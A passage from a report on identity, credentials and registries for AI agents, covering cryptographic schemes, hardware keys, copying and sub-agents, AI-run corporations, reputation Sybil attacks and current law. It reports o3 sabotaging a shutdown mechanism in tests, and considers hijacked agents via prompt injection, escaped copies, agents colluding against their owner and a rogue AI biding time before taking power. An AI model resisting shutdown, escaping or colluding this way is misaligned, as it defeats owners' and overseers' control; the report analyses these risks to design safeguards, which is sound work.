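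A hash chain enforces the message limit. It uses a hash function H, whose output nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. For a budget of five messages, the agent starts from a value s₀ and applies H five times, giving s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), and so on up to s₅. The owner signs s₅. With its first message the agent reveals s₄, and the recipient checks that H(s₄) = s₅. The second message reveals s₃, and the fifth reveals s₀, after which the agent has nothing left to reveal. Each chain works for only one session, so the agent can't reuse it with someone else.

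These limits hold in a session only if at least one of the two agents is honest. An honest agent will stop replying to a rogue one once the message budget is used up, but two rogue agents can ignore the rules and exchange any number of messages.

MAGIQ also links each message to the agent that sent it and to that agent's owner. Avizheh and colleagues give the example of a malicious agent that asks a harmless one to write part of an attack program. The harmless agent's owner could defend themselves by using the record to show who made the request. The security proof covers an attacker who controls several agents and clones them along with their keys. But it concerns only who may communicate and how much, so a message within those limits can still contain a harmful request.

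### AgentDID: no central provider

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no central Provider. The agent's controller creates a decentralised identifier, which points to a record of the agent's public keys on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain jointly. One key pair is for changing the record, and another is for the agent's everyday signatures. If the controller keeps the first pair's private key away from the agent, the agent can't rewrite its own record.

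Issuers then sign credentials about the agent's origin, abilities and legal compliance after testing some of these claims. For example, an issuer can confirm which model the agent runs by asking it to write some text and checking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the model leaves in its output.

When two agents meet, the check is much like steps 4 to 6 of the bank's. The counterparty sends a random number and verifies the signed reply. It confirms that it trusts the issuers, that the credentials belong to the agent presenting them and that they haven't expired. The published procedure has no separate step for checking whether an issuer has withdrawn a credential before it expires.

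It does add two checks on the agent's current state. The first is a small task with a time limit, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash. Completing it confirms that the agent is running and can use its tools. In the second, both agents compute a hash of their conversation so far. If the hashes differ, one of them may have lost part of the conversation, perhaps after a restart.

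Neither check would be likely to catch instance 37 if it were hijacked. It could still summarise a text and look up the date. The hidden instructions came from a web page that the bank never saw, so they wouldn't be in the bank's copy of the conversation, and the hashes would still match. If instance 37 included the web page in its hash, the hashes would differ, but a harmless page would have the same effect. Xu and colleagues aim to detect agents that misreport their state, but by "state" they mean readiness and a matching history, which reveal little about the agent's goals.

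AgentDID is also much slower than SAGA. On a test blockchain, registration took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the main Ethereum network. Checking an agent's identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly because of the blockchain, and the whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds. A bank could probably accept that delay for a £4,000 payment, but it would be a serious nuisance for an agent that contacts dozens of services a minute.

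A decentralised identifier also does not guarantee that a person is accountable for the agent. An issuer may accept control of a website as evidence of who controls an agent. A bank that wants a person it can sue would have to trust only issuers that identify that person.

### Keys that cannot leave a chip

SAGA and MAGIQ assume that honest parties keep their private keys secret. A security chip can make this easier because it signs messages on request without ever revealing the private key it holds. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. If someone copies instance 37 to rented machines, the copy doesn't have the chip, so it fails the bank's challenge unless something on the company's machine signs for it.

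*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide registry based on such keys. Each device could support at most one identity in a given part of the registry, so a scammer who wanted 1,000 hardware-backed identities there would need 1,000 devices. Drake expects this to make large-scale identity fraud too expensive.

The registry would show counterparties how well hardware protects an agent's key, using five tiers. The highest is for keys in a computer's security chip, the second for keys on smart cards and USB security keys, and the third for keys in protected areas of a processor. The fourth is for keys in virtual security chips. Software simulates these chips on rented machines, and the company that controls the software can create them at will. Agents with ordinary software keys could still register in the lowest tier. A bank might accept only the top two tiers, while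 a chat service might accept all five but allow fewer requests from agents in the lower ones.

This arrangement identifies machines better than it identifies instances. If the freight company runs its 100 instances on four servers with one chip each, it can get only four top-tier identities. It could buy 100 USB keys, let several instances share an identity, or accept a lower tier for most instances. Sharing an identity would make it harder for the bank to tell a hijacked instance 17 from a normal instance 37.

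The chip also can't determine why a program is requesting a signature. Depending on how the company has set up the machine, instance 38 or malware might be able to use instance 37's key without reading it. Instance 37 can also still use the key after it has been hijacked. Hardware can keep a credential from leaving the machine, but the company still has to control which software there can use it.

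Drake allows for human operators but does not require them. An AI that nobody controls could in principle register with its own device and build up a reputation, whereas AULA would reject it because it has no accountable owner. Drake compares the registry to an office that issues birth certificates, and leaves abuse to other organisations. Because identities are permanent, an agent would keep a bad reputation, but victims might still have nobody to sue.

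The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an adopted standard and should be cited only as work in progress. This version is due to expire on 16 October 2026.

### Checking the software that is running

Attestation can help identify the program that uses a machine's key, as well as the machine itself. In one common form, as the machine starts up, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and the security chip records the hashes. When the bank sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the recorded hashes. The bank then compares these with the hashes of software it accepts. Some processors can do something similar for a single program in a protected area of memory, and can withhold a key from any program with the wrong hash.

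If the freight company used this method, malware on the server couldn't get instance 37's signature just by requesting it. The bank could also tell if the company had replaced its approved agent program with a different one. AULA's fingerprint of each registered system has a similar purpose.

However, the hashes describe the software when it loaded, so they stay the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the approved program. Prompt injection doesn't even require the usual kind of software flaw. When instance 37 reads a malicious web page, the text in its context window changes, but the program and the model's weights don't. The bank can't keep a list of acceptable contexts, because the context changes with every message.

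The list of acceptable software would be hard to maintain because every update produces a new hash. The bank can't inspect every customer's agent program, so it would have to rely on the company or an auditor to say which hashes are acceptable. It would also have to trust the hardware manufacturer. Drake's draft ranks protected processor areas below security chips partly because manufacturers differ in how well they support attestation.

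### What a passed check proves

If instance 37 passes all the bank's checks, the bank knows that whoever replied could use a particular private key, that a trusted issuer vouched for that key, and that the registry hadn't listed the key as withdrawn. A key held in hardware also ties the reply to a device, and attestation gives the bank evidence about the software loaded on that device.

None of this shows that the instance still has the same goals or instructions as when it enrolled. The issuer might have tested instance 37 thoroughly that day, but the instance may have read thousands of web pages and emails since. Even a full copy of its context wouldn't let the bank confirm that nothing has changed, because the bank would have to recognise hidden instructions that instance 37 itself failed to resist. The bank also couldn't rule out harmful behaviour that came from the model's training.

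The bank can still enforce limits that don't depend on the agent's intentions. If instance 37 is hijacked and tries to send £4,000 to a thief's account, the signature will be valid, but the bank can refuse the payment because the account isn't on the list of approved suppliers in the company's delegation token. If the hijacker instead has the instance order £4,000 of useless goods from an approved supplier, the payment will go through.

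## What happens to an ID when an agent copies itself?

The bank's checks rely on each credential belonging to one agent, but agents are easy to duplicate. Anyone with access to an instance's weights and context window can start a second copy with the same memories and instructions. A registry needs rules about which copies count as new agents and what they inherit.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets a Claude-based assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT-based service, and sends out a group of small Qwen agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wifi. According to the records, a Claude agent approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to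 running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist. It is also unclear how many agents took part. The original assistant and its copies could count as 18 agents or as one, and the whole group, including the GPT-based service and the Qwen agents, could also count as one.

Someone copying an agent can take only its weights, its weights and instructions, or the entire conversation as well, so the copy may resemble the original closely or hardly at all. An agent that runs for years may also have its weights, instructions and memory replaced bit by bit until nothing of the original remains. Agents can work towards the same goal even if their models come from different companies. Watching two agents may not reveal whether they are the same, because they can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

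### Rules for copies, mergers and updates

In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest rules for companies that run agents on behalf of users:

- **New session:** The company issues a new ID.
- **Reloaded session:** If a user saves a session and reopens it later, it keeps its old ID, because past incidents may help explain how it behaves now. The company could instead issue a new ID that links to the old one.
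- **Regenerated reply:** If the user continues from both the old reply and the new one, each branch gets its own ID, with a link to the session they came from.
- **Composite:** Software might combine two people's assistants, have them debate a question and return one answer. The combination gets a new ID that links to both assistants, which may also carry on separately.
- **Fine-tuned model:** Extra training can change a model's behaviour, so the part of the ID that identifies the system changes and links to the original system.

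These ancestor links let a bank dealing with one branch of a session look up incidents from before the split. The other branch's record may also be relevant. For example, if the session read a web page with hidden instructions before it split, both branches have those instructions in their context.

The rules for reloading and branching can conflict. If someone opens the same saved session twice, both copies have a claim to the old ID. The company would have to notice that the first copy was still running and treat the second as a new branch.

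Users can also avoid the links. Chan and colleagues point out that a user could paste the text of an old session into a new one, which the company would record as unrelated. The company could look for similarities between a user's sessions, but this would be more invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high. A user could also combine two company-run instances with software on their own computer without the company knowing. The links are therefore most useful for investigating accidents, where nobody has tried to hide an agent's origins. An escaped copy of instance 42 would have no link to the original unless somebody reported the copying.

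### One agent starts 17 more

Suppose instance 37 gets a large job from the freight company and starts 17 sub-agents to collect quotes, book lorries and pay suppliers. The sub-agents could all share instance 37's credential, each could receive a credential derived from it, or the company could enrol each one separately.

| Source of the credentials | What the bank can trace | What revoking sub-agent 5 stops | What revoking instance 37 stops |
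|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with instance 37 | The company and instance 37 | It has no credential of its own to revoke | All 18 agents |
| Derived from instance 37's | The company, instance 37 and the sub-agent | Sub-agent 5 and any agents under it | All 18 agents, if counterparties check the whole chain |
| Separate enrolment | The company and the sub-agent, but instance 37 only if the registry records the link | Sub-agent 5 | Only instance 37, unless the registry also revokes its descendants |

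Sharing the ID is the simplest option, but it gives every sub-agent all of instance 37's rights. If sub-agent 5 diverts a payment, the bank sees only that instance 37 signed the order. The company might trace the diversion to sub-agent 5 in its own logs, but the registry can stop that sub-agent only by stopping all 18 agents.

With a derived credential, sub-agent 5 has its own key pair, and instance 37 signs a certificate for it. The certificate might allow sub-agent 5 to pay approved suppliers up to £200 at a time until six o'clock. The bank follows the chain of signatures from the sub-agent through instance 37 to the issuer. The bank must also check that instance 37 has every right it granted.

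Even then, the limits can add up. If the company lets instance 37 spend £5,000 a day, and it passes the same limit to each of its 17 sub-agents, they could together spend £85,000 a day. To prevent this, someone has to track the whole group's spending. A hijacked instance 37 could also keep creating sub-agents with valid credentials until the registry revoked instance 37's own credential.

Separate enrolment lets the company decide again who gets a credential, but it is a lot of work for a sub-agent that may exist for only 20 seconds. It also means revoking instance 37 may leave its 17 sub-agents running. To revoke them all together, the registry would need links between their entries, like those in AULA. Derived credentials are probably best for short-lived sub-agents, while separate enrolment with links is probably best for agents that will outlast the job.

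### Two agents with the same key

Instance 37 has so far created its sub-agents openly, but suppose someone secretly copies it along with its private key, which is possible if the key isn't held in hardware. The bank can't tell the copy from the original, and the registry still has one entry with one public key. Questions about the past won't identify the original, because the copy has the same memories.

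The registry might notice if both copies used the credential. For example, the bank might receive an order from the company's server and another from a rented machine abroad a second later. More reliably, the registry could give instance 37 a new random number at each check-in and require that number at the next one. If the copy checks in first, it receives the next number. When the original then presents the old number, this reveals that two agents are using the credential. The registry can't tell which is genuine, so it has to suspend both and ask the company.

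This doesn't detect a copy that never checks in, or one that starts using the credential after the original has stopped. It also doesn't work if all 17 sub-agents share instance 37's credential, because it would then be normal for several agents to use it at once.

An operator might also lend out a credential. Chan and colleagues expect some reluctance, since the borrower could permanently damage the ID's reputation. But they compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, because a registered agent could buy something and pass it on. Nobody would then need to share a key, and the registry would have nothing unusual to detect.

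### Thin and thick identity

Ancestor links and derived credentials help trace an agent to its operator. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible human. They argue that the law will also need thick identity, which divides AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can influence the AIs themselves.

Their reason is that people can't supervise every decision an agent makes. If a shop worker attacks a customer, the law can sometimes hold the employer liable, but it would be perverse if the law could never punish the worker, who could most easily have prevented the attack. Similarly, an operator may take reasonable care and still fail to foresee what an agent will do. Fining the agent could discourage it from causing harm if losing money would make its goals harder to achieve. This doesn't require the agent to be conscious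 or fear punishment.

However, the penalty has to fall on the right unit. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that at least one of them succeeds, Anna can take the blame while Betty carries on. In that case, the law would have to treat them as one unit and punish both.

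If an agent wants a customer to get help, no matter who provides it, its copies would be natural allies, but if it wants to be the one that helps, they might be rivals.

Some experiments suggest that models respond to how people describe the models' identity. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. But the warning also said the shutdown would be permanent, so it's hard to tell whether that or the lack of other copies made the difference.

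### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to provide both kinds of identity. An A-corp would be a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would record its owners and its public keys.

The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue tokens with narrower rights to other agents. In the wifi story, one Claude copy might be allowed to inspect the network settings and another to spend up to $100. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's certificate. If it did, the A-corp couldn't escape liability by blaming a sub-agent.

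If instance 37 and its sub-agents worked for an A-corp, the bank wouldn't need to decide whether they were one agent or 18. It would check that the token covered the payment, and it could sue the A-corp if something went wrong. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable if they had left the A-corp without enough money or used it to hide fraud.

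The certificate is less useful when an agent can act without presenting it. In the story, the agents got onto other people's networks with default passwords. Logging in to a router with a default password doesn't require an A-corp certificate, so the break-in itself might leave no signature for the FBI to trace.

### Would scarce resources group agents by their goals?

An A-corp provides thick identity only if the agents that control it have compatible goals. Arbel and colleagues expect the goals to be compatible without anyone inspecting them. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, which the A-corp would own. An agent with the master key could lose all of these resources by sharing the key with an agent that had different goals, because the law would treat the second agent's spending as valid. The first agent would therefore give broad powers only to agents it was confident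 shared its goals.

Other agents could still do limited work. If the manager's task was to book a flight to Istanbul, it might let an agent that preferred Copenhagen book the taxi to the airport but not the flight. Managers would sometimes misjudge other agents, and their A-corps would run out of money and close. Over time, most surviving A-corps should have leading agents with compatible goals.

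This plausibly explains why badly run A-corps would fail, since ordinary firms face similar pressures. But selection works only after losses occur. If one large theft bankrupts an A-corp, its victims may recover very little. The manager's incentive to protect the master key also doesn't help if someone hijacks the manager. The hijacked manager could use a valid certificate to spend the A-corp's money on the attacker's goals.

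Agents with compatible goals could also work together against their owner. Suppose instance 37 and its 17 sub-agents all wanted to hide money from the freight company. They would have a very clear thick identity as a group, and their agreement would make them more dangerous. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked an A-corp's goals could withdraw its assets and close it, but would have to notice the problem first. Market pressure might not remove such an A-corp either, because undetected fraud can be profitable.

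The argument also assumes that agents can't easily get resources elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues expect that an escaped copy without an A-corp would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. But they admit that some businesses want anonymous customers and others would rather not ask who their customers are, so they want the law to eventually require agents to register and businesses to check agents' credentials. An agent that stole computing power could still avoid both requirements.

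No experiment has tested the whole argument. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation of how language models respond to legal incentives, but responding to a fine is much simpler for a model than judging whether another agent shares its goals.

### Betrayal and the transfer of power to AIs

An AI might also behave well for years, build up wealth through an A-corp, and turn against people once it was powerful enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that without A-corps it would do so less visibly. Authorities could monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets. The AI would also have less to gain from going rogue if it could pursue its goals legally, and other A-corps that benefited from trade would have reason to help stop it. Arbel and colleagues don't claim that A-corps would solve the problem completely.

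Confiscation would work best while the A-corp is still weaker than the government, but a rogue AI might wait to act until it is no longer weaker. Other A-corps might not help either, because many of them might run the same model and share the rogue AI's goals.

A slower danger is that successful A-corps might come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues argue that without A-corps, much of the wealth from automation might go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lost their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or let only A-corps with good records grow large. These measures depend on voters keeping political power once AIs control most of the wealth. If rich A-corps could influence elections and legislation, the taxes and limits might never pass.

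### One actor with many IDs

An A-corp brings many agents under one legal identity. A Sybil attacker could instead set up a separate A-corp for each agent, much as people hide behind chains of shell companies. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs and capital requirements to discourage this, so the scale of such attacks would depend on how much a new identity costs.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on blockchains, shows what can happen when identities cost very little. Its registries have been live on Ethereum since January 2026, and anyone can register an agent without permission. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes the standard's three registries. The Identity Registry lists agents and information about them, the Reputation Registry collects feedback, and the Validation Registry lets agents request independent checks of their work.

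By October 2026, blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities, but the standards behind them are still immature. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI or agents had reached final status, though it notes that people often use standards before they are final.

The number of identities is a poor measure of the number of working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong et al., 2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders. Activity is also uneven across blockchains. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) reports that BNB Smart Chain has 238,206 identities, or 62% of the total, but only 2% of the feedback. Base, another blockchain, has 10.5% of the identities and 79% of the feedback, with about ten feedback entries per identity.

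The volume of feedback on Base doesn't make its ratings trustworthy. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, between 98.7% and 100% of feedback records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry's summary function also takes a plain average, so one extreme score can have a large effect. For example, an agent with scores of 85 and 87 averages 86, but a single fake score of 100 raises that to almost 91.

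Zhang and colleagues report that one fake feedback record with a top score was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. The median cost of submitting a record was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

Xiong and colleagues also found widespread signs of Sybil attacks. They looked for reviewers whose blockchain accounts had received their first funds from the same source. Zhang and colleagues report that this flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as possible members of coordinated campaigns. Without those reviewers' feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have had none. A shared source of funds suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it, so these figures may include some honest reviewers.

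The Validation Registry might have offered better evidence than reviews, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes it as not yet meaningfully populated. The dataset also contains no case of anyone withdrawing feedback.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying feedback to a verifiable interaction and limiting the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder. They would also extend the ban on reviewing one's own agent to accounts funded by the same source as the owner. Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but an attacker could still pay their own agents and get most of the money back. Grouping reviewers by funder would be harder to evade, but it would also reduce the influence of honest reviewers who share a funder.

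### Limiting losses without counting agents

In Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, measured in money, so no one has to work out which identities are fake. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of trust connects them and every link has enough unused capacity. The payment reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases it, while bad feedback uses it up permanently.

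At any time, honest buyers can't have more at risk than the total capacity of the links from honest agents to the attacker's agents. Suppose there are two such links, each worth $10. Even if the attacker creates 10,000 agents that trust each other with $1,000 apiece, every payment from an honest buyer has to cross one of the two links, so at most $20 is at risk.

An attacker could also pose as a buyer and leave bad feedback to use up the trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits the capacity lost this way to (*H* − 1) times what the attacker has paid honest sellers, where *H* is the maximum number of links in a chain. If *H* is 4 and the attacker has paid $100, honest agents can lose at most $300 of capacity.

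Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities on a network based on Ethereum transactions, and losses stayed within these limits. Approving a typical payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. However, the system needs some participants that everyone assumes are honest, because the first links start with them. An attacker who gains an honest agent's trust can still steal up to the limit.

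AgentValve doesn't identify the attacker, so victims may have nobody to sue. A registry that verified operators could count reviews by operator instead of by agent, so 10,000 agents belonging to one company would count as one reviewer. But this would work only if the company couldn't register again under invented names.

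## Who checks agent IDs today, and what would make others check?

Very few services turn away an agent for lacking an ID. By November 2026, several companies and standards bodies had ways to identify agents, but each service could decide whether to use them. Most of these schemes identified a company or a product, so a bank couldn't use them to tell which of the freight company's 100 instances had sent a payment order.

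### What the existing schemes identify

On the open web, the nearest thing to an agent ID is a signed web request. The IETF is developing a standard for this, called Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key on its website. The agent's software signs parts of each request and indicates where to find the key. The receiving website, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, then fetches the key and checks the signature.

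The signing key normally belongs to a company or product, so instances 17 and 37 of an agent would look the same. The signature proves control of a web address but doesn't identify the legal person behind it, and a scammer can rent a web address under a false name.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) explains why websites may want such signatures. An agent that operates a browser clicks through the same pages as a person, so it bypasses the controls that companies place on their interfaces for software. South and colleagues argue that keeping the open web from being locked down will require robust authentication of web agents.

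Card networks have schemes for shopping agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed requests to show shops that Visa has approved an agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens to use in place of a customer's card number. Both schemes identify the shopping application and connect it to a card account. However, an agent outside these schemes can still type an ordinary card number into a checkout page.

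Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* covers an industry conference where the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove pointed out that a credit card isn't strongly tied to anyone's identity.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives agents their own entries in an organisation's directory, where administrators can control what each agent may access. If the freight company created an entry for every instance, it could disable instance 17 and leave the others running. But the directory mainly protects the company's own systems, and an outside bank can't learn from it whether to trust the agent.

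A directory can also create new risks. According to Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure*, the security company Silverfort found that people with a role meant for managing agents in Entra could take over software accounts unrelated to agents.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a system of company identifiers, has the scheme with the strongest check on the operator. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* describes its verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, or vLEI, which lets a counterparty check which organisation an agent acts for and what authority it has. The chain of signatures leads back to a verified person in a verified organisation. GLEIF presents the vLEI as a layer above the agent's own identity, so a company would still need another way to tell instances of the same agent apart.

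| Scheme | What it identifies | Does anyone verify an accountable operator? | Who refuses agents without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A company or application | Not through the signature alone | Websites that choose to |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | A shopping application and a card account | The network approves the application; the card issuer knows its customer | Shops that choose to, though ordinary card payments remain possible |
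| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An agent in one organisation's directory | The organisation controls the entry | The organisation's own systems, if it sets that rule |
| vLEI | An organisation and the authority it has granted | Yes | Counterparties that choose to |

### NIST's guidance

An August 2026 NIST post recommends giving each agent a unique identifier and credentials, and binding them to the user or system that operates it. Inside a company, NIST expects existing standards to meet much of this need, including SPIFFE, which gives identities to running software, and OAuth 2.0, which handles delegated access.

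Consumer agents are harder, because a shop has little control over how its customers set them up. The FIDO Alliance, which developed passkeys, is in the early stages of exploring ways to give agents authenticators tied to their users. NIST warns that people will keep lending agents their passwords unless the secure method is the easy one. Companies similarly struggle to keep a central record of agents that run on employees' own computers.

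In October, NIST followed the post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets, under which each agent should be an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should leave a record it can't alter. The rules about what an agent may do should be separate from its own decisions about what to try, so that a hijacked agent can't loosen them.

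NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to demonstrate the ideas with commercial products and then publish a practice guide. The February concept paper drew more than 600 responses. But *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a talk for 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as "planned".

More mature guidance covers access tokens. NIST (2026) finalised it in September, and its main subjects include protecting signing keys, limiting how long tokens last and revoking them (Help Net Security, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, 2026). The guidance applies to automated services as well as people. An agent scheme could build on it, but it doesn't set up a register of agents.

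NIST isn't a regulator, so a company can ignore the tenets. The US government is some way from meeting them itself. In August, the senior intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Laws and bills

No known law required AI agents in general to register as of mid-November 2026. The closest government scheme is a voluntary one proposed in an Estonian bill. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. It would let a person register an "agent code" that links them to software acting on their behalf. According to the business newspaper Деловые ведомости (*Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026), the bill aims to distinguish a person's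 own actions from their agent's, and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and tied to that person.

ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes a central database that would show which agent acts for whom. The government at first planned to let companies register agents and one person register several, but it dropped both ideas. Initially, only private individuals could take part, with one agent each. The freight company therefore couldn't register any of its instances, and a person whose agent started 17 sub-agents would have only one code.

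Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registering agents achieves nothing unless they also get a strong way to authenticate. People in Estonia can use ID cards with PIN codes, and he warned that giving agents the same powers with weaker protection would lower security overall. This is a sound objection to any registry that gives agents IDs without the keys to prove the IDs are theirs.

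In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, which would have to act in their users' interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says the act could expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

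Some recent state laws require AI developers or auditors to register, but not agents. Under New York's RAISE Act, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state would know who developed a large company's model, but not who runs an agent built on it. California will require people who audit AI systems to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives a starting date of January 2029, although the governor has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Registered auditors could one day help issuers check claims about agents.

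### Agents missing from the records

Many companies don't know which agents they are running. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems, though 68% of respondents were highly confident they could see their agents. Nearly two-thirds had experienced an incident involving agents in the previous year.

These figures need some caution because Token Security, which sells products for managing agent identities, commissioned the survey, and Biometric Update doesn't give the number of respondents. Unknown agents also aren't necessarily harmful. Some are no longer needed but still hold permissions and credentials.

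A company can't enrol an agent it doesn't know about, so even a legal duty to register would leave gaps if companies relied on their own lists. Refusing service to unregistered agents could help. If an agent couldn't reach the company's email or bank account, whoever depended on it would probably complain and reveal that it existed. An agent that nobody needed any more would lose its access.

Outside the company, agents often don't disclose that they are AI. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most had no documented practice of doing so by default. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that John Fiske, who chairs a Kantara Initiative group on digital identity risks, considers agents that pass themselves off as human users one of the biggest risks. He also notes that people can create agents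 without any standard process for issuing credentials.

### When does it pay to refuse an agent?

A service gains from refusing unregistered agents if it would otherwise bear the losses they cause. It also gives up the profit from harmless agents that have no ID. Suppose a fraction *h* of unregistered agents are harmful. Each harmful one causes a loss *L*, of which the service bears a share *s*, and each harmless one brings in a profit *m*. Leaving aside the cost of the check itself, refusing them pays if:

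*h* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *h*) × *m*

A shop might earn £4 from each harmless agent and lose £300 to each harmful one. If 1 in 200 unregistered agents is harmful and the shop bears the whole loss, it can expect to earn £3.98 per agent and lose £1.50, so it should keep serving them. A bank that earns £5 on a £20,000 transfer can expect to lose £100 per transfer at the same rate of fraud, so it should refuse unregistered agents.

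Whether a shop gains from checking IDs depends partly on what its rivals do. If no other shop checks, the harmless agents it refuses will spend their money elsewhere. But if other shops start checking, the scammers they turn away will look for a shop that doesn't. If this raises the harmful share of that shop's agents to 1 in 50, it can expect to lose £6 and earn £3.92 per agent, so it should start checking too. A few large services could therefore lead many others to check IDs.

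This stops working when somebody else bears the loss. If the card issuer covers two-thirds of it, the shop expects to lose only £2 per agent even at the higher rate of fraud, so it has no reason to check. The problem is worse with a company that rents out computers. If an escaped copy pays its bill and uses the machines to attack a hospital, the company makes a profit and the hospital bears the loss. Because *s* is close to zero, hardly any level of harm would make checking worthwhile for the company.

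Liability can change *s* if it falls on the right party. The Hawley–Murphy bill would give businesses a reason to control the agents they run, but it would do less to make a shop check other people's agents. Contracts may then shift the loss to another party. Dickinson Wright describes new terms from a large AI provider under which a business customer is "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the freight company accepted such terms, it would have more reason to supervise its instances, and the provider would have less reason to pay for a registry.

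### Would voluntary adoption be enough?

Hadfield and colleagues hope companies will start checking agents without a new law, and Chan and colleagues also allow for services setting their own rules. Businesses have a reason to cooperate. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, argues that high-stakes sales through agents will keep stalling until companies can tell who they are dealing with. He compares the problem to online shopping before the browser padlock, which gave customers a reason to trust unfamiliar websites with their card numbers.

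Arbel and colleagues accept that a registry would attract voluntary demand, especially for credit and long contracts, where one side wants to know that it can recover its money. But they give four reasons why this won't be enough:

- A victim may never have chosen to deal with the agent. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to ask for its credentials.
- An agent may lie about who it works for, and market demand won't deter it without a way to detect the lie and punish it.
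- Both sides may want secrecy, as when a money launderer uses an agent to buy from an illegal seller.
- A business may prefer not to know. Checking costs money and drives away customers, and a business that never asked can claim ignorance.

Arbel and colleagues would therefore attach penalties to the duties to register and to check. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, which would raise *s* in the shop's calculation. The law could also bar unregistered agents from the financial system and punish anyone who presented false credentials. A lighter version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

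That lighter version is close to what Hadfield and colleagues want, since they also favour stricter checks where the stakes are high. The two groups disagree mainly about what would make companies carry out those checks. Arbel and colleagues have the stronger case on computing power. Banks already lose money to fraud, but a company that rents out chips may never see the damage its customers do, so it is unlikely to turn away paying customers unless the law or its insurer requires it to.

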